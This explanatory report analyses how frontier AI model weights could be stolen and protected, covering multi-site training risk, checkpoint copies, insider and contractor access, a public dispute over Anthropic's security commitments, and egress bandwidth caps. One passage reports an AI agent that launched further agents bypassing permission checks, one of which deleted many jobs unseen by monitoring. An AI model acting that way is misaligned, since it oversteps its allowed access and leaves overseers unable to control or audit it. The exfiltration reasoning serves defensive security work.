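Within one site, adding barriers makes theft harder. If a thief has to get past two independent barriers, and has a 10 percent chance of beating each one, the chance of beating both is only 1 percent. But adding a second site with a full copy of the weights makes theft easier, because the thief can steal either copy.

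If the developer splits the model between sites, a thief has to steal from every site to get all of it. With half of the model at a site with a 1 percent risk of theft and the other half at a site with a 10 percent risk, the chance of a thief getting both halves is 0.1 percent. If both sites held the whole model, the chance of theft would be 10.9 percent, more than a hundred times as high.

However, the advantage of splitting depends heavily on break-ins at the two sites being independent. If intruders at the weaker site had a 20 percent chance of getting into the other, the chance of losing both halves would rise to about 2 percent. Shared flaws would also raise that chance, to as much as 1 percent if every flaw that opened the stronger site also opened the weaker one. Using the same software and passwords at both sites is therefore much more harmful to a developer that splits its model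 than to one that copies it.

### One large campus

With a single campus, the formula has only one term, but that term may be larger. A campus that replaces five sites might hold as many chips as all of them together and employ nearly as many people. It is also an obvious target. Attackers who might have split their efforts among five sites can study just one and spend years trying to recruit someone who works there.

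If the main danger is from insiders, spreading them out may change very little. A thousand employees who are all equally likely to steal the weights pose the same total risk at one site as at five. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. However, a single campus needs only one outer fence and one set of guarded exits, and the developer can spend the whole security budget on them. If the alternative is five sites that each have a 1 percent annual risk of theft, the campus is safer if its own annual risk is below 4.9 percent. If one of the five sites has a 10 percent risk instead, that threshold rises to 13.5 percent. A single campus is probably safer in most cases, though by less than the factor of five in the simple calculation.

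The weakest site might be one that runs the finished model for customers rather than one that trains it. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting the weights of models in use, notes that companies tend to train on purpose-built clusters under fairly tight control, but run the finished model on many kinds of machines, including rented chips and shared data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping the weights in only a few places even when the model is serving customers, such as the data center that trained it.

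Once a developer releases a model and serves it from dozens of places, a fifth training site may add little to the risk of theft. The extra site matters most in the months before release, when the training sites may hold nearly all copies of the weights.

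## Checkpoints and the number of copies

Before a model is released, most copies of its weights are probably checkpoints, which are saved versions that a training run can restart from. Developers save them because large runs often break down. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a Meta run on 100,000 chips would have a failure every 18 minutes. In conventional training, one broken chip stops all the others, and the whole run has to go back to its last checkpoint.

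### What a checkpoint contains

Developers usually train in mixed precision, keeping each weight in more than one format. The chips do most calculations with a two-byte version. The optimizer, the program that turns gradients into changes to the weights, commonly keeps a more precise four-byte version as well, plus two four-byte running averages of past gradients. That makes 14 bytes per weight. For a model with a trillion weights, the two-byte version takes up 2 terabytes and a full checkpoint takes up 14.

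Training recipes vary, so real checkpoints can be somewhat larger or smaller. *The Guts of Large Language Model Checkpointing* (Lockwood and Kartik, 2024) gives the same ratio for OpenAI's GPT-3, with about 350 gigabytes of weights and seven times as much once everything else that training keeps in memory is included. A checkpoint also records how far the run has got through its training data, but that takes very little space.

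A thief needs only the 2 terabytes of weights, because the model runs without the optimizer's records, though these would help someone who wanted to continue the training. A thief who finds a checkpoint can therefore copy just one-seventh of it, and an alarm that reacts only to transfers as large as a full checkpoint would miss the theft.

### From the chips to shared storage

A checkpoint starts as the live model in the chips' memory. No single chip has room for a model this large, so each holds a slice. The training program can read these slices, and so can anyone who can run code with the same permissions. Confidential computing, which hides data from a machine's operator, restricts which programs can read a chip's memory. But as *CloakLM* points out, the weights in that memory are still unencrypted, so someone with physical access and the right equipment might extract them.

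One cluster can hold many complete live copies of a model. Meta's run had 10 to 20 groups of chips, each with all the weights and optimizer state. Each group stayed within one building so that only gradients had to travel between buildings. When a chip failed, only its group had to stop. Smaller groups would have lost less work at each failure, but every group needed enough memory for the weights and optimizer state, which limited the number of groups.

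The first saved copy often goes into the ordinary memory of the server that houses the chips. Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo puts a copy of the model there after every step. *FFTrainer* (2025) describes a system that uses idle network time at every step to back up each server's part of the model in the memory of neighboring servers. These copies disappear when the power goes off, but until then anyone who controls a server's operating system can usually read the part stored there.

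The checkpoint then often goes to drives inside the servers. *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (Lockwood, 2025) analyzed 85,000 checkpoints from 40 large training runs, using data from storage systems made by VAST Data, where Lockwood works. The pattern suggests that developers save frequently to these local drives and copy checkpoints to shared storage less often.

A technician who steals one drive gets only a fragment of a checkpoint. According to *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025), large runs write each checkpoint as hundreds to thousands of files, each with a portion of the weights or of the optimizer's records. But drives break, and someone has to remove and dispose of them. In an earlier Meta run on about 32,000 chips, faulty drives caused 30 interruptions. A growing number of drive failures came from a bug that switched drives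 into read-only mode. Technicians can't wipe a read-only drive by overwriting it, so if it holds part of a checkpoint, the developer has to destroy it or rely on having encrypted it.

Shared storage holds a whole checkpoint in one system as a fixed set of files, which any account or program with permission to restart the run can read. In one of the runs Lockwood studied, which trained a model of about 800 billion weights, a new checkpoint arrived every 40 minutes and took a median of 3.6 minutes to copy. At 14 bytes per weight, that is roughly 50 gigabytes per second. If the system reads as fast as it writes, an intruder could read the 2 terabytes of a trillion-weight model in about 40 seconds, though getting them out of the building would be harder.

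Other large runs save at similar intervals. Meta's run on 100,000 chips wrote to remote storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. *Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes five representative training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. These jobs saved checkpoints of about 1 to 10 terabytes every 200 to 500 steps, or every 28 minutes to nearly two hours. *BitSnap* (2025) also gives a few hundred steps as typical.

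### Copies for restarting at other sites

A developer training a model across several sites wants the run to survive the loss of any one of them. A power cut might erase everything in the servers' memory at one site and make its storage unreachable for days, so at least one recent checkpoint has to be stored elsewhere. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps small records of recent changes in the memory of the same server and its neighbors, for quick repairs, and sends full checkpoints to remote storage in case a whole cluster fails.

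Keeping a checkpoint at every site could also speed up recovery. When a job starts at ByteDance, each server reads an average of between 350 gigabytes and 1.1 terabytes of checkpoint data, and a job can involve thousands of servers. Loading it takes minutes even with the optimizations that Chen and colleagues made. If a software error stopped the run everywhere, sites with their own checkpoints could restart without waiting for the long-distance links.

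If each site keeps one live model and the three most recent checkpoints, a developer with one site has 4 copies of the weights, and a developer with five sites has 20. This counts the live model once per site, although a site run like Meta's would have many copies of it.

The number of these copies a developer needs depends on the training method. In synchronous training, all the live models are identical, so only one group of chips has to write a checkpoint, which is what Meta does. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each group of chips (a learner) has its own version of the weights, so a checkpoint of the whole system includes the weights of every working learner and of the syncer that merges them. With eight learners, a single checkpoint contains nine slightly different versions of the model, any of which a thief could probably use.

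Some newer systems reduce the need for stored copies by letting a failed group recover from a working one. Meta had a strong reason to do this, because with a failure every 18 minutes and a checkpoint every 33 minutes, a run that could restart only from stored checkpoints would usually fail before it saved the next one. In Salpekar and colleagues' system, the other groups keep training while the failed one restarts. A working group then puts its current weights and the optimizer's records into ordinary server memory, and the returning group downloads them. This usually takes less time than one training step, which lasts about 20 seconds. *PHOENIX* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a spare server takes over from a broken one and rebuilds the missing data from copies in other servers' memory.

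These methods have not replaced checkpoints. *Leto* (October 2026), a paper on faster recovery, reports that most training systems still rely on them. Meta keeps checkpoints for restarting the whole run, and Decoupled DiLoCo uses them for failures too severe for the learners to repair among themselves. But a developer could keep checkpoints at one or two sites and let the other sites recover from their peers.

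| Arrangement | Live models | Stored checkpoints | Total copies | Sites with a full copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Five sites, with checkpoints at each | 5 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Five sites, with checkpoints at one | 5 | 3 | 8 | 5 |

Peer recovery cuts the total number of copies from 20 to 8, but a thief can still find the weights at any of the five sites. It also creates a service that sends the entire model on request. A machine impersonating a returning group would receive a current copy within seconds, so the service has to check the identity of every machine that requests one. However, copies in memory last no longer than the run, whereas a stored checkpoint can stay on a drive for years.

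### Copies for testing and release

Checkpoints also leave the training site so that other teams can use them. At ByteDance, a separate group of machines tests recent checkpoints while training continues. Chen and colleagues explain that the usual measure of training error can look stable while the model is losing abilities. If a test reveals a problem, the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint.

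These tests often run in a different data center. They run well enough on older chips, and ByteDance puts the testing clusters wherever it has power and space. Fetching a checkpoint from far away used to leave many chips idle, wasting 16,800 chip-hours per evaluation. The company now copies checkpoints to the testing clusters ahead of time, which has cut the waste to 4,000 chip-hours. The copying follows the regular testing schedule, so full sets of weights routinely go to other data centers.

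Before testing a checkpoint, the system merges its many pieces into a ready-to-run model. This is the most convenient form for a thief, who no longer has to put the pieces together or separate the weights from the optimizer's records. The older machines may also lack newer protections such as confidential computing. If other companies work the same way, a developer that trains at a single site may still have complete copies of its unreleased model in at least two places.

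The developer makes more copies when it moves on to reinforcement learning, gives researchers a version to study, and prepares the model for customers. The teams doing this work have legitimate reasons to want the weights, but they may keep them on different systems.

### Deleted or forgotten

Lockwood's 40 runs produced an average of about 2,100 checkpoints each. Keeping that many for a trillion-weight model would take about 30 petabytes. ByteDance's system can hold exabytes, or thousands of petabytes, so a company of that size wouldn't have to delete them for lack of space. Some old checkpoints are also worth keeping to study how a model's abilities develop or to find out when a fault first appeared. Meta's engineers sometimes spent days tracing errors in the numbers to a particular machine.

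Developers have published much about saving checkpoints quickly but seemingly very little about deleting them. Deletion can be difficult because someone has to remember every place that received a copy, including the testing cluster and any backups. RAND warns that researchers may copy weights to a separate server to work with them, leaving untracked copies inside the company's network. It recommends either making such copying impossible or regularly searching the network for copies.

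A forgotten copy is dangerous partly because nobody is monitoring it. Its server may miss security updates, or someone may change its settings without knowing what it holds. RAND's examples of data exposed by mistake include a 2023 case in which Microsoft's AI researchers left 38 terabytes of confidential data open to outsiders. Nineteen copies of a trillion-weight model, stored at two bytes per weight, would take up the same amount of space.

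Some old checkpoints are not worth stealing. A checkpoint from the last few days of training may be nearly as good as the finished model, while one from the first week is worth much less. A checkpoint from before reinforcement learning would lack some of the finished model's skills, although a thief with enough computing power could try to add them. All checkpoints lose value as better models appear.

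### RAND's advice

RAND recommends that developers gather all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, starting at Security Level 2, which is meant to protect against most professional hackers. It calls this a prerequisite for many other protections. A developer can't restrict access to a copy, or notice someone reading it, without knowing where it is.

At Level 3, the developer should keep the weights in a few centrally managed locations. Training, research and the service for customers may each have a copy, but employees can't freely make more. No more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. A deliberate full copy, for example to set up a new data center, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

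Five training sites could still count as a small number of locations, but the developer could not approve every copy. A run that saves a checkpoint every 33 minutes and stores it at five sites creates more than 200 full copies a day. The developer would instead have to approve the destinations, limit how many checkpoints each may keep, and let software do the copying within those limits. RAND's advice seems compatible with this, since it allows a fixed number of copies that the developer has approved in advance.

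The conflict is greater for systems such as Decoupled DiLoCo, which can add spare chips at new sites during a run. If an executive has to approve each new location before it receives the weights, the chips may be busy again by the time the approval comes. A developer could approve a list of possible locations beforehand, but it would then have to protect all of them, including those it rarely uses.

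### Whether the tenth copy matters

Counting copies can exaggerate the danger. Adding a tenth checkpoint to a storage system that already holds nine doesn't help an intruder who can't read any of them, and an intruder who can read one can probably read them all. The same is true of the 10 to 20 live models in Meta's cluster. So having 20 copies in the five-site example, rather than the 4 at one site, doesn't by itself make the weights five times as easy to steal.

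Extra copies still add some risk, even behind the same controls. If the network carries full checkpoints hundreds of times a day, a thief's transfer is less likely to look suspicious. Copies kept after the training run also give thieves more time to steal them. A developer can limit both problems by keeping only a few recent checkpoints and sending them along fixed routes.

The number of separately guarded places matters much more, but comparing one site with five may overstate the difference. Suppose the developer tests its checkpoints in a separate data center and keeps a research copy in another. Training at one site then puts the weights in three places, and training at five sites puts them in seven. The total is lower if testing and research happen at the training sites, and a developer with five sites might find room for them more easily than one with a single crowded campus.

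A single forgotten copy could matter more than all of this. In the earlier example of five sites that each have a 1 percent annual risk of theft, adding a neglected server with a 10 percent risk would raise the total annual risk from 4.9 percent to 14.4 percent. Finding and wiping that server would help far more than deleting all 15 stored checkpoints from the training sites, because those sites would still have their live models.

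## Staff, contractors and companies with access at each site

Anyone who can reach a machine that holds the weights, in person or through software, could steal them or help someone else do so. A technician who replaces broken servers can touch the machines but may have no password for the training software. A researcher in San Francisco may be able to start a training run in Texas without ever visiting the site. When a developer opens another site, it gives many more people physical access to its machines, but hardly any more people access through software.

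### Who can touch the machines and who can log in

Companies divide the work differently, but a typical arrangement looks something like this:

| Role | Physical access | Software access | Effect of a new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians | Servers and drives | Usually only diagnostic tools | A new crew |
| Guards | The building, often including the machine halls | None | A new team |
| Hardware vendors' engineers | Machines they install or repair | The built-in software of those machines | More visits, roughly in line with the number of machines |
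| Builders and electricians | The building before the machines arrive, and later its surroundings | None | A new workforce |
| Network carriers | Fiber and the rooms where it enters the building | Their own network equipment | More routes and crews |
| Landlord | The building, its power and its cooling | Door locks and cameras | Often a new company |
| Cloud operator's administrators | Rarely any | The systems that manage the servers | Few new people, unless the operator is new |
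| Developer's engineers | Rarely any | The training software and, for some, the weights | Almost no new people |

Many other employees of these companies, such as the landlord's accountants, have neither kind of access. The carriers' crews handle the fiber, but that access is of little use to a thief if the developer encrypts the traffic.

Software access is usually more dangerous than physical access. An account with permission to restart a training run can read a whole checkpoint from shared storage. Stealing the weights is harder for someone who can only touch the machines. In Meta's run on 100,000 chips, each copy of the model was spread over 5,000 to 10,000 of them. If a model with a trillion weights were spread over 5,000 chips, a server with eight chips would store about 3 gigabytes of the weights, or less than 0.2 percent. A technician who unplugged the server would lose even that,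 because the chips' memory empties when the power goes off.

In fully sharded training, more of the model passes through a server than the server stores, so a technician with special equipment might steal more of it by reading the server's memory while it runs. The machines that serve a finished model to customers are an easier target, because a single rack can hold a complete copy.

Physical access probably matters most when combined with someone else's skills. An intelligence agency could pay a technician to plug a small device into a server's management port, then carry out the theft remotely. The technician wouldn't need to understand the training software or even know what the device was for.

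### How the numbers grow

In September 2025, Microsoft expected to have about 500 full-time employees at the first data center on its Fairwater site in Wisconsin, and about 800 at the first two combined. On those figures, a second data center adds about 300 people if it is on the same campus and perhaps 500 if it is elsewhere. Meta forecast at least 500 permanent jobs at its campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, which it designed to use several times as much power as Microsoft's first building. Staff numbers therefore seem to depend only loosely on computing power. The totals include managers and office workers, so they overstate how many people can enter the machine halls, but they may leave out visiting contractors.

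For some jobs, such as guarding, the number of staff needed depends on the number of sites. A guard post staffed around the clock needs 168 hours of work a week, or about five people once holidays and illness are included. Five sites with ten such posts each would need about 250 guards. A single large campus would have a longer fence than any one of those sites, but probably not five times as many posts.

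The number of repairs depends more on the number of machines than on the number of sites. If a developer divides the same chips among five sites, about as many servers will break as before, though each site needs enough technicians to cover every shift. But developers usually open new sites to get more chips, so they need more guards and more technicians.

Construction brings the most people to a site. Microsoft expected more than 3,000 construction workers at peak in Wisconsin, and Meta expected 5,000 in Louisiana. Most builders leave before any weights arrive, but when a campus grows in stages, thousands may be working next to buildings where training is already under way. This is likely at the expanding Wisconsin site, so training on a single campus doesn't keep builders away from the weights.

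The developer's own staff can stay about the same size, because the same researchers can run a job at one site or at five. The developer can also limit what its staff can copy. A policy page by Anthropic (2026) describes controls the company has been planning since 2024. Engineers would get only temporary access to the weights, after giving a reason and getting another employee's approval. Researchers would use tools that work without direct access to the weights.

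However, headcount no longer fully determines how much activity there is on a developer's systems. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of that document, describes how an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor these agents, and staff found out only because of the deletions. The company believes it was an accident but has no record that could confirm this.

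As a rough example, suppose a developer has 100 engineers and administrators with software access to the weights, and 500 people with physical access at each site. Assume each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of trying to steal the weights, and that those with software access succeed half the time, while those with physical access succeed 1 percent of the time. The annual risk of insider theft is then about 0.55 percent with one site and about 0.75 percent with five. Having five times as many on-site staff adds little risk because most of it comes from the 100 people with software access, whose number stays the same.

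If an attacker with physical access succeeds 10 percent of the time instead, the risk rises from 1 percent at one site to about 3 percent at five. So the case against spreading training across sites depends heavily on how well the machines resist someone with physical access. It also depends on whether that person is ever alone with the machines, which rules requiring people to work in pairs can prevent.

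### Who owns the sites

OpenAI's sites show how many companies can be involved. The table lists the arrangements the companies had announced by early 2026 for five sites built for or used by OpenAI. OpenAI has confirmed that it trains leading models at the first two.

| Site | Builder | Landlord | Operator of the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
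| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | A joint venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure | Oracle |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Vantage | Oracle |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Vantage | Oracle |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Related Digital | Oracle |

The five sites have four landlords and two operators. Each builder hires its own contractors, so many more companies have people on site. OpenAI can change the background checks for its own engineers without anyone's agreement. But it would probably have to negotiate with Oracle and Crusoe to change them for everyone who enters the machine halls in Abilene, and those companies would probably have to negotiate with their suppliers.

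A site's operator matters more than its landlord. Oracle can use many of the same administrators and the same software at all four of its sites, so a fifth Oracle site would mainly add people with physical access. A site run by a third cloud company would add a new group of administrators, with separate passwords and more chances for mistakes.

Some operators also compete with the developers they serve. Microsoft's own AI teams train models on the Fairwater network. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as places where customers could use its main Claude models, and all three companies develop their own models. A cloud company might therefore already have a rival's weights in its own data centers.

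### Whether a cloud company's staff count as insiders

Critics and Anthropic employees have argued publicly about this last possibility. They were arguing about data centers that run finished Claude models, but the same question arises wherever a developer trains on someone else's computers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company to making its more dangerous models "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". This commitment was part of ASL-3, a standard on Anthropic's own scale rather than RAND's. The standard covered attackers such as criminal hackers, corporate espionage teams and the company's employees. It excluded state programs that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten other groups with the resources of a state. A footnote also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have lasting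 access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, argued there in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise to resist corporate espionage teams. Anthropic had made no exception for the companies that host Claude, so the promise covered their teams too. Amazon and Google were running Claude in many ordinary data centers, and Microsoft was about to. An executive at one of these companies could order its espionage team to take the weights. Because the company controls the entry records and can choose which machine a new copy of Claude runs on, the team would have as much time alone with the hardware as it needed. Habryka believed that a competent team could then extract the weights without too much difficulty.

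Habryka did not think such a theft was likely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable espionage team at about 50 percent, and the chance that any of them would find an attempt worthwhile within a year at about 6 percent. The entrepreneur Max Hodak thought even this was far too high, because the theft would be a felony and getting caught would hurt Microsoft more than the theft could help it. Habryka replied that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests when it had less to gain. His main complaint was that Anthropic had made a specific promise that outsiders should be able to rely on.

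Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company applied its ASL-3 protections without exception in every environment where it deployed models, including the cloud. According to Habryka, Clinton also pointed to the exclusion of sophisticated insiders. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, initially wrote that Habryka's scenario was out of scope for the same reason. In his reading, "insider" could include people at partner companies.

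Habryka objected that this reading would exclude some 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others he had asked had assumed 50 to 100. Anthropic's reason for the exclusion supports him. The company explained in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the "relatively small number of employees" capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk. That reasoning would be much weaker for thousands of people who work for other companies. Another commenter doubted that Anthropic could exclude a large share of its technical staff and still be well protected against organized crime, since criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account.

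Karnofsky then clarified that by sophisticated insiders he had meant people authorized to access the weights themselves, and said he didn't know why the footnote referred to "systems that process model weights" instead. He therefore regarded cloud employees who could touch the machines but weren't authorized to access the weights as in scope. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but he said that this wasn't his decision and that he didn't know all the details of how the company had checked its partners' security.

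By the end, the two men largely agreed that Anthropic had promised to resist these people, but they disagreed about whether it could. One commenter cited Nitro, the system that Amazon uses to run its cloud servers, which gives even Amazon's most senior administrators no way to log in to a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating such protections. He also noted that Anthropic had published a paper on what data centers would need to resist physical attacks, which he took as a sign that they didn't yet meet the requirements.

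Both points seem sound, because they concern different attackers. A system like Nitro should stop a curious administrator, and it makes theft much harder for a bribed technician with a few minutes alone in a machine hall. It offers less protection against the cloud company itself, which can take its time dismantling a machine and change the entry records afterwards. Developers probably have more reason to worry about the technician, whom a foreign government could recruit without the company's knowledge.

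Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The version that took effect in July 2026 has no list of attackers. Anthropic promises in it to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections and leaves the details to its risk reports. The February 2026 report, published three months after the dispute, still excludes sophisticated insiders and defines them by their access to "systems that process model weights". The August report again includes corporate espionage and excludes sophisticated insiders, according to rud.is. It is still unclear from these documents whether an Amazon technician counts as an insider.

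The July policy also contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Under these recommendations, once AI can automate the work of top research teams, developers should be able to make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. This would mean restricting contractors and employees, including the chief executive.

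According to rud.is, Anthropic warned in its August report that it becomes easier to attack as it uses computers from more providers, some of which have less mature security than others. This is close to the argument against multi-site training, and Anthropic has no obvious reason to exaggerate its own exposure.

### What insiders and contractors have taken

Nobody is publicly known to have taken the weights of a leading model from a training site. The known cases involve trade secrets, access to a model but not its weights, and weights that a developer had already given to outsiders.

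The best-documented insider theft was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the US Justice Department's March 2024 indictment, Ding's job gave him legitimate access to confidential information about Google's AI data centers. Over about a year from May 2022, he uploaded more than 500 files to a personal account, including details of Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. He avoided detection partly by copying the information into a note-taking app on his work laptop and saving the notes as PDFs. During this time he was also working with technology companies in China, one of which he had founded. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

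Ding's method would not have worked for weights, because terabytes of data are too much to paste into a note-taking app. But the case shows how long an employee with legitimate access can go unnoticed. Google confronted him only in December 2023, about 18 months after the first uploads. Prosecutors also said that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to a Google building in the United States while he was in China, which made it look as if he was at work. If employees scan badges for each other, a site's entry records may be wrong even when nobody has hacked them.

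The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a breach at Anthropic by a few contractors at companies that label training data. They exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The key gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off the access within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights or customer data. This is probably the same episode Bloomberg had reported earlier, which involved a private Discord chat.

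The contractors may still have taken something of value. Anthropic reviewed the logs because it was worried about biological weapons, but Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought someone was more likely to use such access for distillation.

The same report showed that Anthropic knew little about many of its contractors. Roughly 50,000 people had access to its models through platforms for collecting human feedback, and only the outside vendors had vetted them. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026, someone with dangerous intentions could probably have got a job at one of these vendors. The Next Web notes that Anthropic also admitted its February report had not considered the platforms as a source of risk. These people worked through a website and had no access to a training site, so the case is weak evidence about technicians and guards. But it suggests that a developer can lose track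 of who its suppliers have hired, and every new site brings more suppliers.

The two leaks of actual weights that RAND counted also began with outsiders who had permission to use them. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted a copy online. In early 2024, Mistral's chief executive blamed the leak of one of its models on an employee of an early-access customer. Both companies had given copies to people at other organizations, whom they could not supervise as closely as their own staff, and neither had lost control of a data center.

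## How a bandwidth cap protects weights at one site

A thief who has broken into a data center's computers, or bribed someone who can log in, still has to get the weights out. Most secrets, such as a password or a page of source code, are easy to send out because they fit into one short message, but a model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up 16 terabits (2 terabytes). The model's answer to a customer's question is usually only a few thousand characters long. If the outgoing connection is just fast enough for these answers, a thief who controls every computer inside could still need weeks to send out the model.

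### The 30-day calculation

Suppose a developer wants the theft of this model to take at least 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. The fastest outgoing connection it can allow is

16,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 6.2 million bits per second

or 6.2 megabits per second. Many home internet connections are faster.

Theft is still possible under the cap, but the developer has at least 30 days to notice the intruder and cut the connection. To finish in 30 days, a thief would have to use the whole connection, which would leave no room for customers' answers, and people would soon complain. A thief who could take only a tenth of it without attracting attention would need 300 days.

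A site that serves customers can't set its cap below the rate at which it sends answers, so the strength of the defense depends on how much text the model produces. A site that is training an unreleased model has no customers, so it could use an even lower cap unless it has to exchange training traffic with other sites.

### Greenblatt's proposal

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, described the idea in 2024 in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. In its most ambitious form, everything the model ever sends to customers would total less data than its weights. A developer could then cap total outgoing data below that size, so a thief could never get the whole model out through the connection.

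Greenblatt argued that this might be achievable for a company's best model. If a company expected to generate far more text with a model than it had trained the model on, it would probably do better to spend more on training. He therefore expected a model's lifetime output to be at most 10 to 100 times the size of its training text, and possibly smaller. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per weight, or 20 trillion tokens for a model with a trillion weights. If the model also generated 20 trillion tokens, at about 17 bits each, its output would total 340 terabits, 21 times the size of the weights. Greenblatt thought it plausible, though very uncertain, that the output could be compressed to 0.1 bits per token. It would then total 2 terabits, an eighth the size of the weights.

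A bandwidth cap may not protect popular models, because they produce too much text. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assumed that 100 million people a day use a model and that each receives ten pages of text. That is roughly 670 billion tokens a day, or 20 trillion a month. Even compressed to 0.1 bits per token, a year's output would be one and a half times the size of the weights. Without compression, the model would produce 24 terabits of text a day, and a cap high enough for that traffic would let a thief send out all the weights in 16 hours.

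Greenblatt suggested several ways to send less. The site doesn't have to send back the customer's question, which is often longer than the answer. If the model writes several drafts or reasons at length before answering, that text can stay inside the site. Researchers who use the model heavily could work on computers in an adjoining secure area, with a separate cap between that area and the outside world.

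Greenblatt put the chance at about 25 percent that such a scheme could, fairly cheaply, make defeating the building's physical security the only way to steal the weights. He put the chance at about 60 percent that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful defense even without a strong guarantee. He had spent 30 to 50 hours on the idea, wrote that he was not a security expert, and had not asked experts to review the proposal. His estimates are best read as one informed person's view that the idea deserved a serious try.

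### Anthropic's controls

In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the places where it keeps weights. Its security systems can block unusually heavy traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time, until even an attacker who controlled much of its network would find it very difficult to get the weights out before anyone noticed.

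Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described the bandwidth cap as more experimental than the company's other new measures, many of which were standard practice elsewhere. The cap had already brought an unexpected benefit, because Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving, and why, before limiting it. The company also saw the controls as preparation for keeping weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside.

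The controls came first in a list of ten notable protections in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February. They were still on the list in August, according to rud.is, but Anthropic had redacted caveats about six of the ten without revealing which. None of these documents gives the limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

Anthropic has meanwhile explored stricter isolation. Its *Previous goals* describes a plan to simulate, on a very small scale, how its work would function on isolated networks with a few limited remote connections. The company planned to list the necessary parts and estimate the costs by mid-May 2026, then moved the deadline to the end of September so that staff could work on more immediate security improvements. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, early discussions left the company skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible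 within one or two years. But by October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had not given the same attention to the physical security that such environments would need.

### How defenders shrink the text

The less data the answers take up, the lower the cap can be. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways to shrink the answers. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic.

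The safest method, which Greenblatt had also proposed, reproduces the original text exactly. The developer keeps a weak model, one whose theft it could tolerate, both inside and outside the protected area. For each token of an answer, the weak model calculates the probability p that the token would come next. Arithmetic coding then uses about −log₂(p) bits for the token, so likely tokens take fewer bits than unlikely ones. A token with a 90 percent chance takes about 0.15 bits, and one with a one-in-a-thousand chance takes about 10. The computer outside runs the same weak model, so it can reverse the process.

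Mistral-7B, a small open model, compressed real conversations between people and chatbots to 18 percent of their original size. Rinberg and colleagues then trained small add-ons for the model on particular topics, such as programming or philosophy. The right add-on reduced the text to 9 percent of its original size, or 10 percent when software predicted the topic from the customer's question.

If the wording doesn't matter, the strong model can also rewrite its answer as briefly as possible. On 90 math competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5's ordinary solutions compressed to 7.3 percent of their original size and its brief rewrites to 3.9 percent. Rinberg and colleagues found that choosing the most compressible of several answers hardly affected accuracy, but they didn't test whether the shorter answers were as clear or as useful for learning.

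The most extreme method sends ten bits per problem. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, attempts a problem and generates ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. Opus answers them, and Haiku tries again. Only the ten answers have to leave the protected area, because Opus's side can run a copy of Haiku to reproduce the questions. On problems that Haiku had got wrong and a stronger model had got right, this method corrected 23 to 72 percent of the errors on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones.

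These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The 72 percent comes from only 12 problems. When Haiku answered its own questions, it corrected 67 percent of the errors on the same problems, and on the competition problems it did slightly better alone than with Opus's help. Opus could also see the correct solutions when it answered, which it couldn't in real use. A developer could hardly offer customers this service in place of Opus.

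Even exact compression can fail in practice, because the two copies of the weak model have to produce identical probabilities, and the same model can give slightly different numbers on different hardware. One small mismatch can turn the rest of an answer into nonsense.

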